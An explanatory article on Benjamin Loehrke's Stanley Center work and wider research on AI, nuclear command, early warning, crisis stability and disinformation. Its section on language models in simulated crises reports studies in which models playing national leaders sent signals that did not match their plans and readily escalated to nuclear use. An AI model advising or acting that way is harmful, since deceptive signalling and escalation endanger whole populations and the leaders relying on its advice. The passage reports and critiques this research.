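# Benjamin Loehrke on artificial intelligence and nuclear stability

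## Who Benjamin Loehrke is and what stability means in nuclear policy

Benjamin Loehrke runs the nuclear weapons work of the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an organisation in Muscatine, Iowa, that brings officials and experts together to discuss international security and publishes the results. Since 2017 he has helped organise and edit work on two developments that could make nuclear war more likely: the large volume of fast-moving and often false information online, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through the world's armed forces. He has been more a convener and editor than an author, and other people wrote most of what the centre has published on AI.

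Loehrke earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Indiana University and a Master of Public Policy at the University of Maryland, according to the Stanley Center's short biography, *Benjamin Loehrke*. He then worked as a senior policy analyst at Ploughshares, an international security foundation. In that job, according to an older Stanley Center biography with the same title, he designed advocacy strategy and coordinated networks of experts who wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and shrink existing arsenals. Both biographies list his fields as arms control, nonproliferation, nuclear strategy and defence budgets. The older one adds Iran's nuclear programme, and neither lists AI.

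The Stanley Center still listed Loehrke as program officer for nuclear weapons in May 2024. Its June 2026 staff list gives his title as senior program officer, so he appears to still hold that post.

### How the Stanley Center works

Max Stanley created the organisation in 1956 as the Stanley Foundation. It took its present name in November 2019 (Discover Muscatine, *Stanley Foundation to Be Renamed Stanley Center for Peace and Security*, 2019), so documents from 2017 use the old one. Its president, Keith Porter, told Radio Iowa that the word "foundation" had misled people into thinking it only handed out grants, when in fact it runs its own programmes.

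The centre's staff usually follow a field of policy and pick a question that seems urgent and neglected. They invite a mixed group to a closed meeting, commission papers from specialists, and publish the papers or a "readout", a short account of the discussion. The centre's project on military AI followed this pattern. Together with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, it commissioned papers from an American, a Russian and a Chinese author and held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York in August 2019. The Swiss government provided the funding, and diplomats, academics and people from industry attended. The papers came out the following June, according to UNODA's *New Paper* (2020).

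A convener of this kind has influence through deciding which questions merit a two-day meeting, who attends and who writes, though little of that influence is visible in the published work. For an October 2017 roundtable on social media and nuclear crises, the organisers brought together Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk; James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar; and John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group. A meeting of deterrence specialists alone would probably have produced a different account of the danger.

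In *Our Approach*, the Stanley Center's staff write that they never set agendas unilaterally and look for common ground among those they invite. But the centre also promotes nuclear disarmament and measures to reduce nuclear risk, and the questions it picks reflect those aims.

The Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), the readout of the 2017 roundtable, is not a statement of Loehrke's own opinions. According to its closing note, it contains the main findings "as interpreted by the cochairs", who were Loehrke and two Stanford scholars, Herbert Lin and Harold Trinkunas. Danielle Jablanski was the rapporteur. The participants attended as individuals and neither reviewed nor approved the readout. A sentence in it may therefore have begun as one participant's remark and passed through four other people before publication. For example, two participants argued that a conflict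 in today's media environment might leave leaders less time to decide. The co-chairs' decision to report this argument is some evidence that it interested them, but weak evidence that any one of them believed it.

### What he has said, signed and published

The best source for Loehrke's own views is a 2020 interview by Jonathan Movroydis for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. Movroydis spoke to Loehrke and the other two editors of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a book that grew out of the 2017 roundtable and has the same title as its readout. In two of his five answers, Loehrke mostly relayed what contributors to the book had argued. In the other three, he spoke for himself about how the project began, how stress affects leaders and the assumptions behind nuclear policy. Nobody in the interview mentioned AI.

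Loehrke came closer to the subject in November 2024, in a thread on the social network Bluesky about a habit he shares with other writers on nuclear policy. Unable to define "emerging technologies" briefly, they write "such as" and add a list, which he called "a rowdy collection of mostly unrelated technologies". One of his examples paired AI with biology. His joke about prose has a serious point, because software that searches satellite images for missile launchers creates different dangers from software that advises a commander, and a list hides the difference. The chapter he had co-signed four years earlier contains a "such as" list of this kind, covering long-range conventional missiles, cyberwarfare and antisatellite weapons.

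That chapter, *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem* (Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, 2020), is the last in the book and the most substantial text with Loehrke's name on it. It draws together the other contributors' findings and adds policy proposals. There is no way to tell which of the three wrote which part. The chapter is about online information, with only one short passage on AI, which concerns the search for hidden nuclear forces.

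Loehrke also co-signed the foreword to the workshop papers, UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), with Brian Finlay of the Stimson Center and Chris King of UNODA. The three warned that some uses of AI could undermine peace, because the technology may be unsafe, speed up fighting or weaken "human control over the means of war". Much of the one-page foreword is thanks, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

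Loehrke helped to bring the rest of that volume to readers, but its arguments are other people's. Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center wrote the workshop summary, in which she recorded disagreements among the participants, for instance over whether existing international law is enough to govern military AI. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote the introduction to the papers, and she is the one who discusses AI and nuclear weapons at length. The papers are by Paul Scharre, Vadim Kozyulin and Wu Jinhuai. In his paper, also published separately as the Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Scharre compares military AI to computers or electricity, a technology that will spread through every part of an armed force.

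Loehrke has therefore made few direct statements about AI, and the only one about AI and nuclear weapons together is that passage in a chapter with three authors. The passage is brief because its authors could assume readers already knew how nuclear stability works.

### Stability between nuclear rivals

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for arms, so that war would not start by accident or misperception. Crisis stability is a narrower condition in which neither side sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first during a confrontation. Trinkunas and colleagues use "crisis stability" both in a limited sense, based on the forces each side has, and in a broader sense that includes efforts to limit arms races and keep communication open. The broader sense is close to what others call strategic stability.

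Stability in the limited sense depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both rivals have it, a surprise attack leads to the attacker's own destruction, so neither has much to gain from striking first. Counterforce, the targeting of an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities, threatens this capability. A planner may see counterforce as a way to limit damage by destroying missiles before they are launched, but to the country that owns the missiles, it looks like preparation for a disarming attack.

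Take two invented rivals, A and B. A has 100 nuclear missiles, all in fixed silos whose positions B knows, and B has enough accurate warheads to destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack. A would then have ten left to retaliate with. If B also has missile defences that can stop eight, two get through. (Defences sound harmless, but strategists have long regarded them as bad for crisis stability, and this is the reason: they work best against an arsenal that a first strike has already thinned out.)

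Now suppose a crisis, in which A's leader must choose between firing at once and waiting. Let *F* be the harm A expects to suffer in a war that it starts, *S* the harm in a war that B starts, and *p* the leader's estimate of the chance that B is about to attack. Firing first costs *F* for certain. Waiting costs nothing if B holds back and *S* if B attacks, so its expected cost is *p* × *S*. On this crude reckoning A does better to fire first only when

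*p* > *F* / *S*.

Suppose *F* is 90, in arbitrary units. If A's missiles could survive an attack, going second would be only slightly worse than going first, perhaps 100, and A's leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before firing made sense. If the missiles are vulnerable, going second would leave A almost disarmed against B's remaining forces. If that outcome is 150, the threshold drops to 60 per cent, even though A's leader is no more aggressive and B may have no intention of attacking.

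The danger grows when B makes the same calculation. B's leaders know that A is now easier to alarm, so they have more reason to fear an attack from A and to consider forestalling it. A's leader can guess their reasoning and raises *p* again. This cycle can bring two governments closer to war even though both want to avoid it.

Matthew Bunn (2026), who teaches nuclear policy at Harvard, distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive use of nuclear weapons in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. Use is pre-emptive when a leader believes that an attack is coming, and preventive when a leader wants to stop an adversary from acquiring a dangerous capability. He separately lists the "force protective" motive of a leader who must use weapons or lose them. In the invented case, A's leader has both the pre-emptive and the force protective motives. The case also shows the arms-race side of strategic stability,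 because A can ease its fear over some years by building more missiles, which B will then see as a threat.

One objection to the sum is that no sane leader would start a nuclear war on a 60 per cent hunch, since *F* stands for a national catastrophe whatever the result, and waiting at least leaves a chance of escaping it. Bunn grants much of this. He writes that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war hard to imagine, and he puts more weight on miscalculation, accidents and decisions based on wrong information. But wrong information directly affects *p*, the chance that B is about to attack. Nobody can observe that chance, so a frightened person has to estimate it from reports that may be false. Loehrke told Movroydis that nuclear policy assumes decision makers can "cautiously interpret information, deliberate, communicate, and navigate crises", and he found the Cold War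 record of their doing so frightening.

### Warning, command and the time to decide

The reports reach a leader through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. NC3 is a counterforce target because missiles that never receive an order are as useless as missiles destroyed in their silos. Much of NC3 also serves conventional military operations, and Trinkunas and colleagues, drawing on Acton, worry that this could lead a state to misread an attack. In a conventional war, B might attack A's radars or satellites only to weaken A's conventional forces, but A could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike and fire in response.

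A state with vulnerable missiles can strike first, wait to be hit, or launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The advantage of launch on warning is that B gains less by attacking if it expects its warheads to fall on empty silos. The danger is that A's leader must act within minutes on sensor data alone, and cannot recall a missile if the sensors are wrong. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke put the flight time of a Russian land-based missile to the United States at about half an hour. Detection, assessment and the sending of orders must all fit within that time, and in some scenarios the leader has four minutes or less, according to the Stanley Foundation readout.

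The United States is in a much better position than A. It also has missiles on submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find, so a successful strike on its silos would not disarm it. For that reason the three authors write only that "some" people regard the silo missiles as weapons to use or lose. The pressure to launch on warning comes from wanting to save one part of the arsenal, and a president could in principle resist it.

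That reassurance holds as long as the submarines stay hidden. The authors write that machine learning combined with large numbers of sensors has an "increasing potential" to reveal where missile submarines and mobile launchers are. They don't estimate how near that is, and it would be hard to do, because an attacker would have to find nearly all of the hidden forces at the same time and track them until its weapons arrived. But a government can begin to worry without proof that its submarines are visible, since the sum above depends on what the leader believes about *S*.

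States with few weapons can least tolerate such doubts. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke fear that if emerging nuclear powers come to think new technology could disarm them, they may favour using nuclear weapons first or adopt "fail-deadly" doctrines. Under such a doctrine, retaliation goes ahead even after an attack has killed the leaders who would have ordered it. This depends on predelegation, in which a leader authorises a subordinate or a machine in advance to act without a further order.

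## AI in military decisions and nuclear command

A fail-deadly system that launches on its own is an extreme case. The foreword to the 2019 workshop papers, which Loehrke signed with two others, warned more broadly of unsafe technology, faster fighting and weaker human control, but did not explain how these would come about. Explanations come from Melanie Sisson, Jennifer Spindel and the discussion papers, and much of what they describe involves software that only gives advice.

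The workshop participants distinguished machine-assisted decision making from machine autonomy, according to Sisson's summary in the UNODA volume. In the assisted case, software might sort satellite images while an officer decides what they mean. An autonomous system acts under authority that people gave it in advance. The participants thought the consequences for international peace were still largely unclear and advised against alarmism.

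The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a Washington roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. It lists eight areas of a nuclear force where AI could be used, from weapons research and maintenance to early warning and advice for a president. Participants thought AI might pose less risk in research and could pose extreme risk in decision support. They also complained that debate is unproductive when people treat AI as a single thing. Loehrke had made a similar complaint in his 2024 thread about "such as" lists.

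### Trusting a system nobody can check

According to Sisson's summary, her participants expected armed forces to link many AI systems together, and this complexity would make a malfunction in the command system harder to trace. People who cannot check a system's advice must decide whether to trust it, and the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice an error. The error may be accidental or the result of an opponent tampering with the data. A leader who fears the consequences of delay is also more likely to reject surprising or contradictory information. This tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it is called automation bias.

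Paul Scharre's Stanley Center paper offers some evidence that the bias is strong. In one experiment, people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building during a simulated fire, even after the experimenters told them the robot was broken. Scharre and Spindel both cite the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British aircraft and an American one in 2003, killing three airmen. Spindel stresses that Patriot has an automated mode in which it can fire without human action. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop both times and still failed to stop the launches. If he is right, keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised in 2024, helps only if that person is willing to doubt the machine.

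In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that many such warnings assume careless armed forces. He says militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly, and can train operators to resist automation bias. He expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, then to trust it too little as the software improves faster than its reputation. Eventually their trust may match its performance.

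However, the last stage depends on experience, and officers get very little of it from nuclear warning. A driver whose map software is wrong finds out within minutes. An officer watching for missiles may see false alarms but, with luck, never a real attack, and so can't learn how well the system would detect one. Horowitz's argument is more convincing for maintenance or logistics, where users see the results every day.

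In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired US Air Force general John Shanahan worries about systems that people don't think of as nuclear. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. A small error in one AI model could pass into the next and grow. Leaders might then be confident in an account of events without knowing that AI had helped produce it.

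Observers disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, while participants at the 2026 roundtable assumed that parts of NC3 already use it. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on uses such as NC3 cybersecurity. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions, since software that guards a network against intruders counts as AI in NC3 but has no part in a launch decision. Scharre and Depp add that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations, notably in Iran, which is the indirect route Shanahan describes.

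### Early warning and false alarms

Machine-learning software learns to recognise things from examples, usually a great many. Scharre compares armed forces with Waymo, a self-driving car company whose cars had driven over ten million miles on public roads by 2018 and which was simulating ten million more each day. Armed forces have little comparable data about war, and nobody has any about a nuclear missile attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks. The software could then learn any mistakes in the simulation.

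The best-known false alarm involved no machine learning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported five American missiles in flight, after its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level, according to Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. Spindel writes that five missiles seemed to him too few to begin a nuclear war, and Nazir and Imtiaz add that he understood how the satellites worked and how they could fail. An officer reading a warning from an opaque learning system would lack that second advantage. (Petrov's job was to report up the chain of command, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm as well, so it is too simple to say that he alone prevented a war.)

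Petrov was asking how likely an attack was before he considered what the machine reported. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *b* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *h* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in a million, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over a million days, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, one true one. Any single alarm therefore has about one chance in 1,000 of being real, even though the system is right on 99.9 per cent of days.

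In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100. An alarm from the same system would then mean a 91 per cent chance of a real attack, which is above both thresholds for firing first in the example of countries A and B. But this assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in calm times. More aircraft and missiles are moving in a crisis, and an opponent may be trying to fool the sensors. If false alarms rise to one day in 20, the chance that an alarm is real falls to 17 per cent. Nobody can measure in advance how common false alarms will be in a crisis, so the officer on duty would not know which figure to believe.

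A second detector helps a great deal if it makes its mistakes independently. In calm times, alarms from two such systems together would raise the probability that an attack is real from one in 1,000 to about even. But if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, the two may make the same mistakes, and the second alarm would add little evidence.

Nazir and Imtiaz report that an Indian officer claimed 94 per cent accuracy for an AI targeting system used in the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan. They take this to mean that one strike in 17 may have been wrong. The true share of wrong strikes could be much higher or lower, depending on what the officer meant by accuracy and how many of the objects the system examined were real targets.

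Spindel's introduction to the UNODA volume is more hopeful about early warning than the three papers it introduces. She writes that all three authors oppose letting AI make launch decisions but see promise in using it for nuclear warning. Scharre says only that accurate warning of a surprise attack "could be stabilizing", and then explains why the data for it do not exist. Vadim Kozyulin, of the PIR Center in Moscow, warns that using AI to assess and answer threats would raise the risk of unintended conflict. The Chinese paper, which Spindel credits to Wu Jinhuai but which the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association signed, says that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers but does not discuss nuclear launch or nuclear warning. None of the three papers argues for letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

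Her argument for it is reasonable. An AI system might have flagged the five missiles of 1983 as an oddity, as Petrov did, and passed the case to a person. A system that flags oddities is also much safer than one that reports attacks, because its false alarms take up some of an officer's time instead of frightening a leader.

### Speed and predelegation

Good warning software could also give leaders more time. Spindel notes that a nuclear missile can reach its target in as little as eight minutes, so even one minute saved in recognising a launch is valuable. Horowitz adds that the extra time could let a leader think slowly and deliberately. But AI also speeds up conventional war. A government that expects to lose a conventional war before it can reach a considered decision has a reason to adopt launch on warning, or to authorise others in advance to launch nuclear weapons.

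Scharre's example is the stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe nearly 10 per cent off American share prices within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that war has no referee to call time out, so states would have to build their own circuit breakers. The Chinese paper accepts high speed more readily. It predicts "flash wars" in which autonomous fighting between machines may be "the only way out", and lists reaction speed among the biggest advantages of AI weapons. Scharre thinks every military has an interest in avoiding such a war, but each side's fear of being slower pushes it towards one.

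One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable defended the slowness of messages between governments and consultation among officials, because the delay gives people time to cool down or correct a mistake. On this view, a faster warning system helps only if it gives the leader more time to decide. That gain disappears if a general uses the extra minutes to demand an earlier decision, or if the opponent deploys faster missiles.

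Predelegation removes the delay altogether. Scharre argues that it would be dangerous even if the machine worked perfectly. He cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders decided to attack if the Soviet Union shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but changed their minds when it did so a few days later. A machine ordered to carry out the original decision would have attacked as intended.

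The Soviet Union came close to this kind of arrangement with a Cold War system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. He doubts that many states would want a modern version, since leaders dislike limiting their own choices. But he and Joshua Schwartz found in 2025 that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible, because the leader has less chance to back down.

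Kozyulin writes that as software improves and crises leave less time, officials may hand threat assessment to a machine without ever making a political decision to do so. It could happen as "a purely technical unwitting" step, for example in a routine upgrade. This seems more plausible than a new system like Perimeter, and harder for an outsider to notice.

### The search for hidden missiles

Horowitz's main conclusion is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously. Trinkunas and colleagues had identified the threat to that confidence in 2020, writing that machine learning and sensors could reveal submarines and mobile launchers. Kozyulin had already raised the same fear from the Russian side. He imagined fleets of uncrewed vessels tracking submarines across the oceans, and precise low-yield nuclear weapons destroying command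 centres.

Horowitz doubts that the search will succeed soon. An attacker that had found every mobile launcher would still have to send their positions to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, and even a narrow passage would need a great many sensors.

Another invented example shows how hard it is to destroy every launcher. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only about a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20, and on average two would survive. Two surviving nuclear missiles would probably deter the attacker. But the technology may still frighten the defender, which would expect to lose 18 of its 20 launchers in an attack.

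Spindel similarly writes that "the mere perception" of such a capability is destabilising because it is enough to create use-or-lose pressure. She also objects to the hope in the Chinese paper that AI will predict the outcome of wars more accurately. In her view, uncertainty helps keep nuclear rivals cautious, and a leader who feels sure of the result has less reason to hold back.

Fear of this kind may also feed an arms race, though the authors disagree about whether one exists. In 2019, Scharre thought that competition in military AI did not resemble earlier races over battleships or nuclear weapons. He was more concerned that competitors would cut corners on safety to be first. The Chinese paper quotes a prediction of an "algorithm race" between major powers. Kozyulin expects countries that fall behind to look for cruder ways to threaten their rivals, and cites Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered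 underwater drone designed to carry a thermonuclear weapon to an enemy's coast. Spindel describes a cheaper response, in which the weaker state raises its alert level and delegates launch authority in advance.

If Horowitz is right, the greatest danger comes from countries with small or exposed arsenals, the same group that worried Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke. The Pentagon gave nuclear AI low priority, which fits his theory because the United States can rely on its submarines. But this is only one case, and the Pentagon may have had more pressing uses for AI.

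### Language models in simulated crises

The 2019 papers are mostly about software that classifies images, steers vehicles or coordinates weapons. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, can give a leader a written argument for a course of action, which is more persuasive than the output of those systems. Shanahan considers language models an underestimated risk. An analyst might use one to help write an ordinary assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning, with no sign that a machine was involved.

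Researchers have begun to test what such models would recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) placed three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. Each model played a national leader who received intelligence reports and could escalate in a range of ways. The models reasoned about their opponents' thinking and sent signals that did not match their plans. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, and Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, did not restrain them. Nazir and Imtiaz add that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal under acute pressure.

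Earlier experiments suggest the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 paper on the language of prompts, reviews two of them. Rivera and colleagues found escalatory tendencies across several models in 2024. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected their answers significantly.

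That sensitivity limits what anyone can conclude from Payne's results. He ran every simulation in English, and the paper on prompts raises the question of whether another language, such as Japanese, might bring out more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, cites research on how much trivial features of a prompt can change a model's answer. Developers have also released newer models since Payne's tests. Nazir and Imtiaz overstate his findings when they write that his work "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, because it showed only that three models did not observe it in one kind of game, where nobody could die.

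A government would also be more likely to use a language model as an adviser than as a head of state. The danger would then depend on how often a frightened leader followed the model's advice. A simulation in which models play the leaders cannot measure that.

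## Disinformation, social media and leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis

Leaders in a crisis also hear from journalists, rivals, supporters and strangers. Loehrke's work on these sources came before his centre's work on military AI. He told Movroydis that it began in spring 2017 at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, with the question "could a tweet lead to the outbreak of nuclear war?" President Donald Trump was then using Twitter to threaten the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, and Loehrke said the war of words "certainly felt destabilizing". Most research on how leaders think in a crisis predated social media.

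Loehrke, Lin and Trinkunas raised the question at the October 2017 roundtable, which Loehrke remembered as one of the more interesting workshops he had hosted or attended. The organisers arrived thinking about an adversary misreading a single tweet, but left more worried about the whole information ecosystem, meaning the media, platforms, sources and habits through which publics and leaders get information. A second workshop, at the Hoover Institution, brought together forty specialists in fields from psychology to nuclear strategy. Many wrote chapters for *Three Tweets to Midnight*, which Hoover published in 2020.

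The book argues that leaders under stress rely on mental shortcuts, and that social media give them more information, faster, much of it before anyone has checked it. Theories of nuclear deterrence mostly assume careful, rational leaders, so the book argues that crises between nuclear powers may be harder to control than those theories suggest. Contributors to the book doubted parts of this argument.

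### Stress and mental shortcuts

Heuristic thinking is fast judgement by mental shortcuts. In *Retweets to Midnight*, the book's opening chapter, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) accept that it serves people well in daily life but are concerned about its use in decisions with catastrophic consequences. Loehrke told Movroydis that stress degrades leaders' thinking, making them more likely to reject information that contradicts their earlier beliefs and to misinterpret an adversary's messages. According to the Stanley Foundation readout, stress also narrows the range of options a leader considers, and leaders who feel they are already losing may take irrational risks. In the earlier example of countries A and B, a leader who entered a crisis expecting an attack would discount evidence that none was coming.

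Trinkunas and colleagues cited research suggesting that people tend to think slowly and reflectively when the stakes are high and the matter affects them personally. They left open how far this would offset the pressure to think fast in a crisis. They also conceded that few academic studies had tested whether social media encourage heuristic thinking.

How much the objection matters depends on the time available. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had days to deliberate, and high stakes could make him careful. A leader with four minutes may be unable to think slowly, even if he or she wants to. Slow thinking does not always help, either. Paul Slovic and Lin argue in their chapter that people become numb to very large numbers of deaths, so a leader could deliberate for a week and still not feel the difference between a hundred thousand victims and a million.

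According to the readout, the co-chairs thought false information was most likely to matter before the moment of decision, during the days, weeks or years in which a leader forms a picture of the adversary. A leader with only minutes to decide will fall back on that picture. This slower influence is more plausible than a president ordering a launch after reading one tweet. It is also much harder to test, because the effect of years of online reading is hard to separate from everything else that shaped a leader's beliefs.

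### Information that nobody has checked

During the Cold War, leaders relied mainly on intelligence services, armed forces and diplomats, who made many mistakes but had procedures for catching them. Trinkunas told Movroydis that unvetted information now reaches leaders through their smartphones. False information also has an advantage, according to the readout, because checking a claim takes more time and money than inventing one.

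Loehrke said that a leader's "mental bandwidth will be throttled during a crisis" just as outside information pours in, and that the gap between the two "seems like it is widening". He offered this as an impression, without measurements. If he is right, even accurate information can do harm by taking up attention that a leader needs for something else.

The clearest example of a falsehood reaching a senior official comes from December 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed a false news story that Israel had threatened his country with nuclear weapons. He responded with a warning on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". The two countries were not in a confrontation at the time and no crisis followed, so the episode is weak evidence of what a leader would do when deciding, with advisers, whether to launch nuclear weapons.

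The case of Jeremy Corbyn, who led Britain's Labour Party in the 2017 election, shows how precisely someone can target a leader. Moderate party officials disliked the messages he wanted to send to voters. According to Trinkunas, they bought Facebook adverts that only Corbyn, his closest aides and left-wing activists would see, so that this group would think the messages were running widely. Trinkunas said that platforms let advertisers target fifty users or fewer, so a foreign government might do the same to another leader. But the officials worked for Corbyn's party and knew what he expected to see, which a foreign government usually would not. The deception also did not have to withstand scrutiny in an intelligence briefing.

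In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. Mark Kumleben and Samuel Woolley, who wrote the book's chapter on automated propaganda, use the alert to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose. After repeated false alarms, people might learn to ignore a real one, or false messages might cancel a genuine warning. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke call the case a "useful hypothetical", which is fair, since no adversary was involved. The false alert also came from an official channel, the kind of source people are supposed to trust over social media.

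The same technology can help people find the truth. One roundtable participant used live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean missile while it was still in the air. Bellingcat, a network of citizen investigators, exposed falsehoods about Russia's part in shooting down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine. The co-chairs thought such work mattered little to intelligence services, which have better sources. But they also thought it made it harder for governments to keep secrets and might make some leaders more cautious.

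Publishing accurate information can also do harm in a crisis. Jablanski and colleagues imagine a group like Bellingcat finding the Soviet missiles in Cuba on commercial satellite images and publishing them on 12 October 1962, before Kennedy had seen any evidence of the missiles. Public alarm might then have denied him the days of private discussion in which he chose a blockade over an invasion.

### Deterrence theory and public threats

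Lin overgeneralized when he told Movroydis that most writing on nuclear deterrence dates from the 1980s and assumes rational actors. The opening chapter he co-wrote cites Robert Jervis, a political scientist who was already arguing in the 1980s that misperception was a common cause of failed deterrence. Loehrke was more careful, crediting scholars since the late Cold War with building an understanding of crisis psychology. The book's new claim is that social media make known weaknesses worse.

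Deterrence can also work on leaders who are far from perfectly rational, as long as they fear retaliation. Ending a crisis is harder, because each side must read the other's signals correctly and be able to back down. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill argues in her chapter that leaders are tempted to use "extra-factual information", such as rumours and claims that nobody can verify at the time, to rally their own public and look determined. The adversary's public may then become frightened and demand a response. Both governments are left with less room to retreat, although neither intended this.

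Trump's messages to North Korea in 2017 fit this part of the argument better than the part about disinformation. On 11 August he tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded" in case North Korea acted unwisely. No forger or foreign agent was involved, and his administration treated his tweets as official statements. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that he worried about a miscalculation if Trump kept tweeting this way. His fear was reasonable, but the crisis passed without war, and nobody knows whether the same threats would have been less dangerous in a speech.

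Leaders create some of the danger deliberately. Kristin Ven Bruusgaard and Jaclyn Kerr point out in their chapter that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if no crisis could ever turn nuclear. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent therefore has a reason to leave some doubt about what will happen next, and false information is one way to create that doubt.

### Do influence operations change minds?

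An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a foreign public or its leaders believe or do. Trinkunas and colleagues expected these operations to become more common because they cost little and rarely provoke retaliation. The Oxford Internet Institute had already found targeted online campaigns in 48 countries, though that count does not measure how well the campaigns work.

The book's largest body of data comes from Kate Starbird of the University of Washington, who studied 1,353,620 tweets about NATO, three-quarters of them retweets, from 513,285 sources. Her team grouped the accounts into five clusters by what they said and how they interacted. One cluster was made up of left-wing critics of the alliance, and another of Trump supporters and members of the alt-right. Official Russian and pro-Russian accounts mingled with both and amplified their messages. This let activists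 spread messages that suited Moscow without knowing it.

Loehrke concluded from this study that the campaign "itself isn't a crisis", but that if it succeeded for long enough it could strain the allies' commitment to defend one another, on which NATO's deterrence depends. Starbird's data on who shared what with whom do not show that anyone changed their mind about NATO, and many of the activists probably opposed it already.

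Ben O'Loughlin, who studies political communication, raises this doubt in his own chapter. He argues that people interpret events through long-held stories about how the world works, which are very hard to dislodge. He saw too little evidence that political messages on social media persuade people better than older media do. Such messages may simply make existing opinions more visible. His objection weakens the claim that foreign propaganda converts whole populations, but a leader may still feel pushed towards war if propaganda brings existing hawks onto the streets or makes them look more numerous than they are. O'Loughlin accepts that false information could be a powerful tool for mobilising people.

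The 2017 Qatar crisis shows how hard it can be to tell whether disinformation caused a leader's decision or merely provided an excuse for it. In May of that year, hackers reportedly planted inflammatory statements attributed to Qatar's emir on the country's news agency. Qatar denied the statements, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates then cut ties with it and closed their air and land routes to it. The readout says disinformation "sparked" the crisis. In the interview, Trinkunas said the Saudis and Emiratis used a false story to justify a hostile step of their own. If he was right, few of the decision-makers were deceived, and they might have found another pretext.

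The other episode was a campaign to present a chemical attack by the Syrian government as a hoax. Some of Trump's supporters took up the claim and opposed his missile strikes on Syria, but he ordered them anyway. The campaign was pushing for restraint, so disinformation does not always drive a crisis towards war.

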